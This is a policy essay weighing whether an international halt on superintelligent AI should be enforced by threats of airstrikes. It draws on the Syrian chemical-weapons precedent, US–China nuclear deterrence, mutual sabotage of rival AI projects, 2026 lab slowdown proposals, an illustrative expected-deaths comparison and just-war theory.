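On 4 April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Three days later the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base the attack had come from. About a year later, chlorine killed 43 people in Douma, near Damascus, and American, British and French forces hit three sites linked to Syria's chemical weapons program.

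The first strike didn't prevent the attack in Douma, though investigators have not confirmed any use of sarin since that strike. There were few reports of gas attacks of any kind after the second. By then Assad had retaken most of the rebel areas around Damascus and had less use for gas, so the strikes may be only part of the reason. Neither strike made him disclose what he was hiding. In 2020 the OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare it, and Syria did nothing. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

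The hidden weapons were discovered only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) says that more than 100 sites, besides the 26 Syria declared, may have been involved in the program. In May 2026, inspectors working with the new government found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) reports that the bombs matched those used in 2017 and the rockets matched those fired at Ghouta.

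The new government has since declared another production plant and a chemical used to make nerve agents, according to Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026). It destroyed 42 empty aerial bombs in August and a first chemical missile in November (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026). The OPCW's council restored Syria's voting rights in July (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026).

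The full extent of Syria's program may never be known. After Assad fell, Israel bombed chemical weapons sites to keep their contents from extremists. That fear was reasonable, since 75 undeclared cylinders later vanished from a site near Aleppo. But Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff that the air strikes had made the remnants harder to trace, and that he didn't expect a completely accurate declaration.

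### How far the precedent reaches

Syria is a weaker precedent for striking non-parties than it first appears, because the United States threatened Assad only after he had gassed civilians. It had known about the arsenal for decades without threatening war over Syria's refusal to join the convention. The equivalent in AI would be a holdout whose system had already killed many people, the one case where titotal thought a threat might work. MIRI's draft would allow an attack long before that point.

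The amount Assad held back is also a problem for supporters of a halt. Nobody knows how much it was, but 1% of the stock he declared would have been 13 tonnes, enough for many more attacks. Removing the other 99% would still be a large success for chemical disarmament. An AI holdout that surrendered 99% of its 100,000 H100 chips, however, would keep 1,000, enough for a training run at the draft's limit.

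## The United States and China: threats between nuclear powers

Iraq, Iran and Syria had no nuclear weapons when other countries bombed or threatened them. The United States and China lead the world in AI, and both have nuclear weapons. If one of them joined a halt and the other refused, the threat of an airstrike would have to work on a country that could destroy its attacker's largest cities.

### Why the threat is hard to believe

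China has at least 600 nuclear warheads, and the United States has several thousand. For an American threat to work, China's leaders would have to believe that the United States would risk losing Los Angeles to stop a training run that might be harmless. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". They add that leaders with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. That disbelief makes an attack less likely and the threat of one less believable.

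A holdout could also exceed the limit in steps so small that its rival would not see any one of them as worth a war. It could train one model slightly above the limit, wait, and then train a slightly larger one.

Nuclear weapons don't protect a country from every attack, though. India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases in May 2025, and Ukrainian drones hit Russia's nuclear-capable bombers the following month. Neither attack led to nuclear war. But both countries were responding to violence. India blamed Pakistan for a massacre of tourists, and Ukraine had been fighting a Russian invasion for three years. A government that bombed a data center to enforce a halt would be using force first.

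The closest precedent is from 1969. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought over their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. China had tested its first bomb five years earlier and had few ways of delivering one. By October it was negotiating about the border, perhaps because of the threat, but it kept its nuclear program even though it was far weaker than the China of 2026.

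The economist Thomas Schelling explained how one nuclear power can credibly threaten another. A president's threat to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute will probably convince no one, but he can take a step that makes war somewhat more likely and leave the other side to decide whether to let the danger grow. Kennedy's naval blockade of Cuba in 1962 worked partly this way. Rendall and colleagues think the superpowers might run such a risk again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

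The threat of a strike is of limited help to a halt. Supporters want to stop ASI long before anyone is close to building it, but the threat would be most believable when a rival had almost succeeded. By then a strike might come too late, and a government that expected to be safe from all its enemies within months would have strong reason to keep going despite the threat.

### What a strike could set off

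A missile with a conventional warhead looks much like a nuclear one on radar, so Chinese officers might have to guess which kind was coming, with only minutes to decide. Attacking aircraft would have to get past air defences deep inside China. If they destroyed radars and command posts on the way, the raid could look like the start of an attempt to disarm the country. A government that fears losing its nuclear weapons has a reason to use them early. MIRI's draft requires an attacker to make a public statement, but that would help only if Beijing believed it.

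One night of bombing would probably not be enough either. China has many data centers and makes some of its own chips, so the attacker would have to strike repeatedly.

China could also retaliate without nuclear weapons. It might fire conventional missiles at American data centers, and if the exchange stopped there, both countries would have lost chips that a halt is meant to limit. But nobody could count on that. Iran gave warning before it retaliated against the United States in June 2025, but in the next war it closed the Strait of Hormuz. China could similarly escalate by attacking Taiwan, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips.

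### A halt that begins with both of them

Supporters of a halt mostly accept this and answer that the two countries must found the halt together. The draft by Scher and colleagues has them do so, so the coalition would need force only against weaker states. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, made a similar point about a coordinated slowdown in a comment that appears in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He thinks the United States and China are "all you'd need to begin with", since other countries would follow them.

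This is convincing as a starting point, because the two countries and their allies control the chip supply. A smaller state that wanted to build ASI would also lack a great power to protect it.

Seven of the weaker countries also have nuclear weapons, and Russia has about as many as the United States. The coalition could probably stop Russia by denying it chips, but if Russia got enough chips anyway, a threat to bomb it would be hardly more credible than a threat to bomb China.

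The plan also offers no good way to respond if one of the founders defects. If the United States did, Article XII of the draft would let China bomb data centers in Virginia, but the threat would be as hard to believe as before, and the coalition would have lost one of its two leaders. The United States and its allies supply most of the equipment for making advanced chips, so they could partly cut off a Chinese project's supply of chips, but China could do much less to hinder an American one.

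Defecting from a halt would still be harder than never joining. Inspectors would know where the large clusters were, and a government that wanted to restart them would have to expel or deceive the inspectors. The shutdown switches that Scher and colleagues suggest could stop a defector's clusters without a missile strike, but a government that had decided to leave would look for ways to disable the switches first.

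### Attack without a treaty

All of this assumes that the superpowers will leave each other's AI projects alone unless a treaty provides otherwise. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that they won't. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if an American project built a vastly more powerful AI, China would be at America's mercy if the project kept control of the AI, and China's survival would be in danger if it didn't. They therefore expect China to try to disable such a project before it finishes, and the United States to do the same to a Chinese one. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

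They think the threat is believable because large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to damage. A rival could begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on the data centers. They treat some version of this as the default and recommend making it more stable. Under their proposal, governments would decide in advance which projects they will tolerate and which steps they will take against the rest. Governments would also build data centers far from cities and accept inspections, with AI to help the inspectors. They consider treaties ineffective without a threat of force behind them. They also warn against an American crash program to build superintelligence, which they expect would typically end in "extreme escalation".

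If this is right, it largely answers the objection to a halt. The threat of attack would already exist, and an agreement would only add rules about when and how governments may carry it out.

### Unclear red lines

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on what would trigger an attack, because a nuclear strike is easy to recognise but nobody has defined what makes an AI project threatening. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code it added to its own systems. A government could have taken this as a sign that AI was about to start improving itself without human help, or merely as evidence that Claude was a useful workplace tool. No government has said that it responded with sabotage.

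Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that MAIM can slow AI without a war only if each of the main players believes that pressing ahead carries a substantial risk of sabotage or military escalation. A government that considers superintelligence a fantasy won't expect anyone to fight over it, and could cross a rival's red line without knowing it existed. In April 2025, David Abecassis of MIRI published an analysis of the changes MAIM would need before it could work as deterrence.

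The scheme may also become less stable over time, because each side would have to watch and sabotage more sites as training gets cheaper. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect hardware and training methods to keep improving, so they think MAIM would probably be temporary. They find eventual escalation "quite plausible" unless the rivals reduce the threats they pose to each other.

It is also unclear whether milder attacks would work, as Rendall and colleagues note about cyberattacks. Suppose China corrupts an American training run and sets the company back three months. The company improves its security and starts again, so China then has to try something more drastic. The victim may also misidentify the attacker and retaliate against the wrong country. A government that starts with sabotage to avoid a war could end up having to choose between launching missiles and giving up on stopping the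 project.

The prediction that governments would attack each other's projects by default looks weak so far. In September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said of the Chinese: "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters." MAIM depends on this belief. But Bessent concluded from it that the United States couldn't pause, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Rendall and colleagues also don't think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence. Supporters of a halt therefore can't claim that the superpowers already live under the threat that a treaty would create, only that they might if the race continues.

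### Two risks of war

Rendall and colleagues describe several other ways an AI race could lead to war, most of which don't require anyone to bomb a data center.

Competition speeds up the automation of warfare, which leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis. A country that was falling behind might let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system, which could launch missiles if the country's leaders had been killed, is a partial precedent.

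AI also makes it harder to judge which country is stronger. Governments can't count the abilities of an enemy's AI systems the way they count its planes and missiles, and existing tests measure those abilities badly. Two governments could both expect to win a war, and one of them might not know that its networks were already compromised.

The most direct danger is that one country comes to fear losing its nuclear deterrent. This could happen if its rival seemed close to an AI that could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence without gaps. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such systems, and that even ASI would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. He may be right, but a frightened government could still be quick to attack in a crisis. Taiwan adds to the danger because the two countries already dispute its status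 and both want its chips.

If racing to develop AI carries its own risk of war, only the difference between that risk and the risk from a halt counts against the halt. Critics usually compare a world in which governments threaten war over AI with a peaceful one instead. A halt that brought a 3% chance of war between the superpowers would look terrible compared with no chance at all, but it would reduce the risk of war if the alternative were a race with a 5% chance. These figures are invented, and Rendall and colleagues don't offer any of their own.

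Critics still have two good replies. First, the United States and China could fight over Taiwan even if neither had any AI, so that risk is not a reason for a halt. Second, governments have options besides racing and a halt enforced by military threats. They could agree on better crisis communications and keep machines away from nuclear launch decisions without halting anything. They could also sign a halt that rules out attacking nuclear powers, which would remove much of the race's danger without adding the danger of enforcement. The risk of war in a race therefore strongly supports restraint but gives only weak support for threatening Beijing.

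### Middle powers as enforcers

If the superpowers won't restrain themselves, other countries might try to restrain them. One proposal is for middle powers, such as Japan, Germany and Brazil, to form a coalition. It would put economic pressure on any state that pursued ASI, and would recognise its members' right to defend themselves against such a state. A co-author, replying to a critic on an internet forum, expected the members to need at least some of these measures. The co-author hoped that if the superpowers still refused to stop, sanctions would slow them enough for the coalition to prepare a military deterrent.

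The critic doubted that sanctions would work on a government that thought it was two to five years from ASI, because it would accept enormous losses for a chance at a decisive advantage. The critic added that the United States could pressure the members one at a time and offer each a reason to leave. The author conceded the second point and suggested heavy penalties for leaving, but thought the coalition would ultimately depend on how much its members feared ASI, including the prospect of permanent domination by whichever superpower built it.

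The economic half of this plan would have some leverage. ASML's chip-making machines come from the Netherlands, South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need, and Japan supplies essential materials. A coalition that withheld all of these could slow AI development in both superpowers, but this would not affect the chips they already own.

The military half is much weaker. Of the countries likely to join, only France and Britain have nuclear weapons, and Britain draws its missiles from a stock it shares with the United States. France bombing an American data center is even harder to imagine than China doing so. Many middle powers also depend on the United States for their defense. Washington used that dependence to stop the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear programs in the 1970s, and could use it again to break up the coalition.

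### The slowdown proposals of 2026

In 2026, the companies that build the most advanced AI began to ask for ways to slow its development, but none of them talked about using airstrikes to enforce a slowdown.

In Anthropic's June statement, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The company expects it would do so if other developers at or near the frontier also did, and if everyone could verify it. A meaningful pause would need well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. Anthropic says training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and the incentive to defect quietly is "enormous" because whoever carries on could inherit the lead. Anthropic asks who would decide whether someone had broken the deal, but proposes no penalty, military or otherwise. The Council on Foreign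 Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the plan as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The full text, which thezvi prints, contains nothing about enforcement and no request that anyone slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) that the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause, but wanted to be able to have one later with support from a third party. The letter's vagueness helped it attract signatures, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

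The four biggest labs went further on 12 September and endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a plan for it. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, report that the industry's proposals depend on the companies working together and, to an extent, on government regulation. They list competition, profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles. Companies can't use military force against their competitors, so it would be strange if their plans relied on it. But regulation by one government doesn't bind companies in another country, and Bessent's reason for not pausing was that "the Chinese won't pause".

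The two governments have meanwhile been talking. In May they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington in September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They made no major breakthrough. In Shenzhen in November, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*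 (2026).

None of these reported commitments limits how powerful an AI either country may build, so there is nothing yet to enforce. The United States had also tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to technology only days before the November meeting, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). But the crisis channels are worth having even if no halt follows, because a government that sees a strange failure in its networks could ask the other about it before deciding that it was under attack.

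The critics' objection therefore doesn't apply to any of these proposals as they stand. Someone can support Anthropic's conditional pause and still find the threat of an airstrike on China absurd. But the proposals avoid the objection partly by describing a halt that everyone joins, with little about what would happen if someone carried on.

### Verification with a right to resume

The United States and China could enforce a halt without military strikes. Each would monitor the other, and if one were caught training a forbidden model, the other would be free to do the same.

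Nuclear powers have usually limited their weapons in this way. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles in front of each other's inspectors, as an example of successful verification. The treaty had no article on military action. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking it. After years of argument, the United States withdrew in August 2019 and tested a banned type of missile within three weeks. By then the treaty had lasted 31 years. The treaty is a better precedent for an agreement between Washington and Beijing than anything that happened to Iraq or Syria. It also counts against the parity reply, unless supporters of a halt stretch "coercion" to include the threat to build weapons again.

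The prospect of restarting the AI race won't deter a government that expects to win it, so much depends on how leaders see the race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* makes the usual comparison to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by carrying on while the other stops. But a leader who fears ASI no matter who builds it carries on only because the other side might, and good inspections can remove that worry. Bessent gave both kinds of reason in the same week, saying that the Chinese wouldn't pause and that falling behind would be worse than anything else. Inspections might change the first but wouldn't change the second.

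Whether the right to resume can protect a halt also depends on timing. A cheat's head start is the time the other side takes to notice plus the time it takes to restart. If inspectors need one month and the restart takes three, the cheat gains four months. Anthropic says that the length of task its models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, so at that pace the cheat would be one doubling ahead. That would put the other side at a disadvantage, but probably not a decisive one. If AI took over the research and progress became eight times as fast, the same four months would contain eight doublings, or a factor of 256, and the other side might never catch up. The right to resume can therefore protect a halt only if the limit is well short of the point where AI speeds up its own development, and the companies say they may be close to that point.

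Governments could shorten the delay by keeping their research teams together and their data centers ready to run. That would make cheating less attractive, but the race could then restart within weeks of a false alarm, so inspectors would need to be accurate as well as fast. Dismantling the hardware would make a sudden restart less likely, but it would give a successful cheat a longer lead.

If a third country such as North Korea built a secret cluster, the United States and China would gain nothing by resuming their race with each other. They would have to keep chips away from it and, if that failed, use sanctions or force. So mutual verification could replace military enforcement between the two countries that can do each other the most harm, provided they stop early enough and both would rather stop than win, but it can't replace enforcement against anyone else.

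## Is the threat of war worse than the risk from AI? A worked comparison

The critics' objection assumes that threatening military force is worse than the AI risk it would reduce. People can test this assumption by writing down their guesses about both risks, checking whether the assumption follows, and seeing which guesses most affect the result.

The inputs in this example are illustrative. The estimates of AI risk and of deaths in a nuclear war are based on some research, though both are very uncertain. The chances of defiance, a strike and escalation are invented.

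### When force is worth adding

Imagine two versions of the same halt. Both cap computing power, send inspectors and put sanctions on holdouts, but only one adds a threat of force. If expected deaths are all that matters, the threat is worth adding when:

(fall in AI extinction risk due to force) × (deaths from extinction) > (added chance of nuclear war) × (deaths from that war)

Both sides should cover the same period, such as the lifetime of the halt.

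Suppose there is a 20% chance that some state defies the halt, and a 50% chance that the coalition strikes if one does. That makes a 10% chance of a strike. If the target has no nuclear weapons, perhaps 1% of strikes would lead to nuclear war, for example because a nuclear-armed ally joined in. The threat would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of nuclear war. If the target does have nuclear weapons, suppose 20% of strikes would lead to nuclear war, so the threat would add 2 percentage points.

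Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, and a large nuclear war might kill 5 billion. The expected deaths from war are therefore 5 million if the holdout has no nuclear weapons and 100 million if it has them.

Now suppose that a halt without force would leave a 6% risk of extinction, and that force would cut it to 4%. With 8 billion people alive, that cut would save 160 million lives in expectation, so force passes the test against either kind of holdout. If force cut the risk only to 5.5%, it would save 40 million lives in expectation, which would still be well worth it against a state without nuclear weapons, but not against one that has them. To break even, force would have to cut the risk by 1.25 percentage points against the nuclear-armed state and by about a sixteenth of a point against the other.

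### Crediting force with the right amount

The comparison should count only the AI risk that military force itself would remove. As titotal pointed out, that reduction may be small in a world alarmed enough about AI to consider a strike.

For someone who thinks the risk is 16% with no halt and 6% with a halt that has no force behind it, the halt saves 800 million lives in expectation without any military threat. If adding the threat fails the test, the sensible response is to delete the military clause and keep the halt. The government could also apply the clause only to states without nuclear weapons.

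The case for force is stronger if, as critics may argue, a halt without it is useless because one holdout would ruin it. The risk would then stay at 16% without force and fall to 4% with it, so force would account for the whole 12-point reduction. That reduction would save an expected 960 million lives, compared with 100 million lost to war.

The critics' argument needs two claims, that a halt is useless without force and that force is too dangerous. With these inputs, both can be true for a nuclear-armed holdout only if the entire halt would remove less than 1.25 percentage points of risk. Someone who puts the total risk from AI at one in ten thousand can consistently hold both claims, even about a holdout without nuclear weapons. The claims conflict for someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects the halt to remove most of it, unless they think a strike is far more likely to end in nuclear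 war than the example assumes.

### Threatening a strike and carrying it out

When a threat of war deters a state, no strike happens, so the threat's benefits and costs come from different events. The cut in risk from 6% to 4% could arise as follows. Three of the six points come from secret projects and other dangers that airstrikes can't reach. The other three come from open defiance, with a 30% chance that some state defies the halt and a 10% chance that its project then kills everyone. The threat lowers the chance of defiance to 20%. The coalition strikes in half of those cases and always succeeds, which leaves a 10% chance that a project goes ahead, or one point of risk. Of the two points saved, one comes from deterrence and the other from bombing.

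The cut to 5.5% could arise if the threat deterred nobody and only half the strikes stopped the project for good. A 10% chance of a strike would then lower the chance of a dangerous project by only 5 percentage points, which would reduce the risk by half a point.

Suppose a nuclear-armed state has defied the more successful threat, and the coalition must decide whether to strike. A strike would remove a 10% chance of extinction, or 800 million expected deaths, but create a 20% chance of nuclear war, or 1 billion expected deaths. So the coalition shouldn't carry out the threat, even though making it passed the test. The threat passed because, in expectation, deterrence saved 80 million lives without causing any deaths. The strikes included in that test saved another 80 million lives but caused 100 million deaths.

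The holdout can do the same calculation and may conclude that the coalition will back down. A strike against a state without nuclear weapons would save the same 800 million expected lives and kill 50 million people, so that threat is much more credible.

A firmer threat can make a strike more or less likely. If the coalition raised the chance that it would strike a defiant holdout from 50% to 90%, and the chance of defiance fell from 20% to 5%, the overall chance of a strike would drop from 10% to 4.5%. If the chance of defiance fell only to 15%, the overall chance of a strike would rise to 13.5%. The result depends on how much the holdout cares about being bombed, which is hard to learn without testing it.

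Threatening to do something wrong also raises a moral question. Hendrickson, in *In Defense of Realism*, discusses how the philosopher Michael Walzer reluctantly accepted nuclear deterrence, although it rested on a threat to kill millions of civilians. "We threaten to do evil in order not to do it," Walzer wrote, and he thought the threat defensible compared with carrying it out. Threatening to strike an empty data center at night is far milder. But nuclear deterrence required each superpower only to refrain from attacking the other, while a holdout would have to give up a project that it might consider harmless and valuable.

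### Estimates of the risk from AI

The most widely quoted figures come from a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

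The wording of the question doesn't seem to explain the median. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the surveyors asked about such outcomes in four ways, and three gave a median of 5% and the other 10%. Critics think the result is exaggerated, as the title of Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* indicates. Some of them complain that speculation about the future distracts people from existing harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. That doesn't show that 5% is too high, though it may be a good reason to spend more effort on those harms. The enormous spread of the answers is a better reason to distrust any single number. Kauk also notes that superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, differ from experts in the field by roughly a factor of ten.

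Estimates from well-known individuals differ just as much. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists probabilities of "doom" from Geoffrey Hinton (10–20%), Yoshua Bengio (20%), Paul Christiano (46%) and Yudkowsky (above 95%), and notes that they don't all mean the same thing by the word. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, but most people who attend such a meeting already think the danger is serious.

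Kauk also asked 241 language models the researchers' question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence, since the models probably learned the number from published polls. About a fifth of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

None of these figures can go straight into the formula. The survey had no questions about how much risk would remain under a halt, or how much of that risk a threat of airstrikes would remove. The 16% used above matches the survey's mean, but the other AI risks in the example are guesses.

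The survey question also covers disempowerment, which people might survive. One AI safety researcher guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people alive at the time, on average. If that is right, and the two-point cut is in the risk of takeover, the cut saves 80 million lives instead of 160 million, which is no longer enough to justify the threat against the nuclear-armed state.

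### Estimates of deaths in a nuclear war

Climate and crop modellers published the figure of 5 billion in 2022. In the largest war they modelled, 4,400 warheads hit cities in the United States, Russia, China and several other countries, and kill 360 million people directly. The burning cities send 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out, and the soot blocks sunlight for years. Harvests of the main crops fall by about 90% at the worst point, and more than 5 billion people starve, which is more than nine tenths of all the deaths.

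The modellers assumed that all international trade in food would stop. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* cites other research suggesting that continued trade, rapid adaptation and food aid could prevent many, perhaps all, of these deaths. It also cites work showing that even a smaller nuclear war would severely disrupt trade, so preventing these deaths would require a lot of cooperation from countries outside the war soon after it happened.

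Experts also disagree about the soot. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that did no modelling of its own, found that uncertainty builds up at every step from the explosions to the famine. It suggests that countries would probably use about half of their arsenals. Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) reports that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at American nuclear weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons influences their judgment. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

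Five billion is probably too high for a war between the United States and China, because China has far fewer warheads than Russia. In one of the modellers' smaller wars, between India and Pakistan, 500 warheads of the same size kill 164 million people directly and leave 2.5 billion to starve. With a 10% chance of a strike, force would have to cut the risk of extinction by at least this many percentage points:

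| Chance that a strike leads to nuclear war | 360 million deaths | 2.5 billion deaths | 5 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 0.09 | 0.6 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 1.6 | 3.1 |

The chance of escalation matters about as much as the death toll, and there is even less evidence about it. Israel or the United States has attacked nuclear sites outside an existing war four times, once each in Iraq and Syria and twice in Iran, and no nuclear war followed. But even if each attack had carried a 10% chance of nuclear war, there was about a two-in-three chance that none of the four would cause one. There is no record of strikes on a nuclear power's data centers, so we can't show that a critic who puts the chance of escalation at 50% rather than 20% is wrong.

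### What the sum leaves out

A strike can start a conventional war. If every strike led to a war as deadly as the one in Iraq, with about 460,000 extra deaths, a 10% chance of a strike would mean 46,000 expected deaths. That is less than 1% of the 5 million in the non-nuclear case, even though a conventional war is by far the most likely way for a strike to go wrong. People who distrust calculations with small probabilities and billions of deaths have a point here, because the deaths they can predict best barely affect the result.

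The example also assumes that the coalition strikes only real holdouts. But governments can go to war over weapons that don't exist, as the invasion of Iraq showed. If false alarms add another 5% chance of a strike on a nuclear-armed state, expected war deaths rise from 100 million to 150 million, while the benefit stays at 160 million at most. A holdout could also have a false alarm, and might shoot first if it saw bombers moving to forward bases. According to an article from the Carnegie Council, a government can rarely be sure whether an enemy is preparing to attack or only taking precautions.

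Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposes a pause, argued in 2023 that any global authority strong enough to enforce one would make a permanent worldwide tyranny unacceptably likely. Such a tyranny might kill few people and still be one of the worst things that could happen, so counting deaths would miss most of the harm. If the military clause raises the chance of such a tyranny by half a percentage point, and a permanent tyranny is half as bad as extinction, the added risk is equivalent to 20 million expected deaths.

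Inspectors and chip controls create some danger of permanent world rule even without airstrikes, and that part of the danger doesn't count against using force. A right to bomb any country on one's own evidence would add to the danger, because a would-be world government would want that power. But a halt would also reduce the danger that whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence could rule permanently. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

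Belrose also doubts that a halt would lower the risk from AI. Researchers would have only weak models on which to test safety methods, and the least careful work might move to countries outside the agreement. Chips would keep improving. At the rate Belrose cites, the same money would buy sixteen times as much computing power after ten years, so AI could make a dangerous jump if the halt then ended suddenly. If Belrose is right, a threat that prolonged the halt would make things worse. The argument about chips applies less to MIRI's draft, which would keep most chips under supervision, than to a pause that left hardware alone.

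A halt also delays the benefits of advanced AI, and a threat that prolongs the halt delays them further. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would have prevented 5% of those deaths, each year of delay means 3 million more deaths, and ten extra years mean 30 million. That is close to the 40 million lives that the weaker version of the threat saves. Nobody knows whether 5% is realistic, and an AI trained only on biology might provide some of those benefits without breaking the halt's rules.

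Counting future generations, by contrast, makes the threat of war much easier to justify. Extinction would prevent all later lives, while the survivors of a nuclear war could probably rebuild. If extinction prevented 80 billion later lives and a nuclear war prevented none, the break-even cut for the nuclear-armed state would fall from 1.25 points to about 0.11. If the number of future people were large enough, the slightest reduction in AI risk would justify almost any war. Most people would take that as a reason to limit the weight given to future lives, rather than as a reason to go to war.

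### Attacking a state that means no harm

Many people think that some acts are wrong even if they save lives on balance. Just-war theory, the main tradition of thought about when war is permissible, requires that a war have a just cause, be a last resort, do harm proportionate to the good it does, and have a reasonable prospect of success. Enforcing a halt is hardest to justify against a holdout that sincerely believes its project is safe.

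War can be a last resort even if governments haven't tried everything else for as long as possible. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer says that governments should prefer milder measures that promise similar results, but that the time available depends on the case. In his example, the Six-Day War of 1967, Egypt could keep its regular army on Israel's border indefinitely, while Israel had little time for diplomacy because it depended on reservists who couldn't stay in uniform for long. A training run could set a similar deadline. But data centers take months or years to build, and a coalition that did nothing in that time could hardly claim that it had no other choice.

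The prospect of success depends on whether the target can replace its chips. If it can, a single raid would probably fail this test.

Judging proportionality is like doing the sum above, except that most people consider it worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. If a death in a war the coalition started counts ten times as much as a death it failed to prevent, the 5 million expected deaths in the non-nuclear case count as 50 million. Force is still proportionate if it saves 160 million lives, but not if it saves 40 million. Against the nuclear-armed state, it is disproportionate by a wide margin in both cases.

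Just cause is the hardest test. Walzer rejects purely preventive attacks but allows a state to strike first when it faces a "sufficient threat", which requires an obvious intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk. A holdout close to building ASI might meet the last condition, but it has no intent to injure anyone. Walzer also writes that fear alone gives no right to attack, and that an arms build-up isn't a threat unless it breaks a limit the states had agreed on. This makes force easier to justify against a party that cheats on a treaty than against a state that never signed it.

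David Luban is more willing to allow preventive war. He thinks a general right to it would make wars too common, but he defends a narrower right to stop serious threats from rogue states. The abstract of Luban (2016), a Russian translation of part of his 2004 article, excludes threats whose gravity has nothing to do with the target's deliberate actions. A country that builds a training cluster acts deliberately but doesn't intend the disaster, so the exclusion may or may not cover it. Luban includes the exclusion because the doctrine would otherwise justify too many wars. That reason favours sparing the sincere holdout, since many countries do things their neighbours consider reckless.

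Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, worries more about how permitting preventive war affects other states. If two rivals both accept preventive war, each has reason to fear that the other will strike first, and so to strike before it does. Shue makes an exception for enemies who will attack no matter what anyone does, but a holdout that wants AI to make its people rich isn't that kind of enemy. A numerical limit on computing power would help, because states below it would have little to fear from the coalition. But governments could still cite the precedent in disputes unrelated to AI. At least one philosopher has disputed the general claim that permitting preventive war makes war more likely, using game-theory simulations in which it didn't lead to more wars.

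Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane also argued that preventive force may sometimes be justified, though another Carnegie Council essay disputes this. Buchanan and Keohane's proposal would make governments answer to others both before and after they attack, while MIRI's draft requires only a review afterwards.

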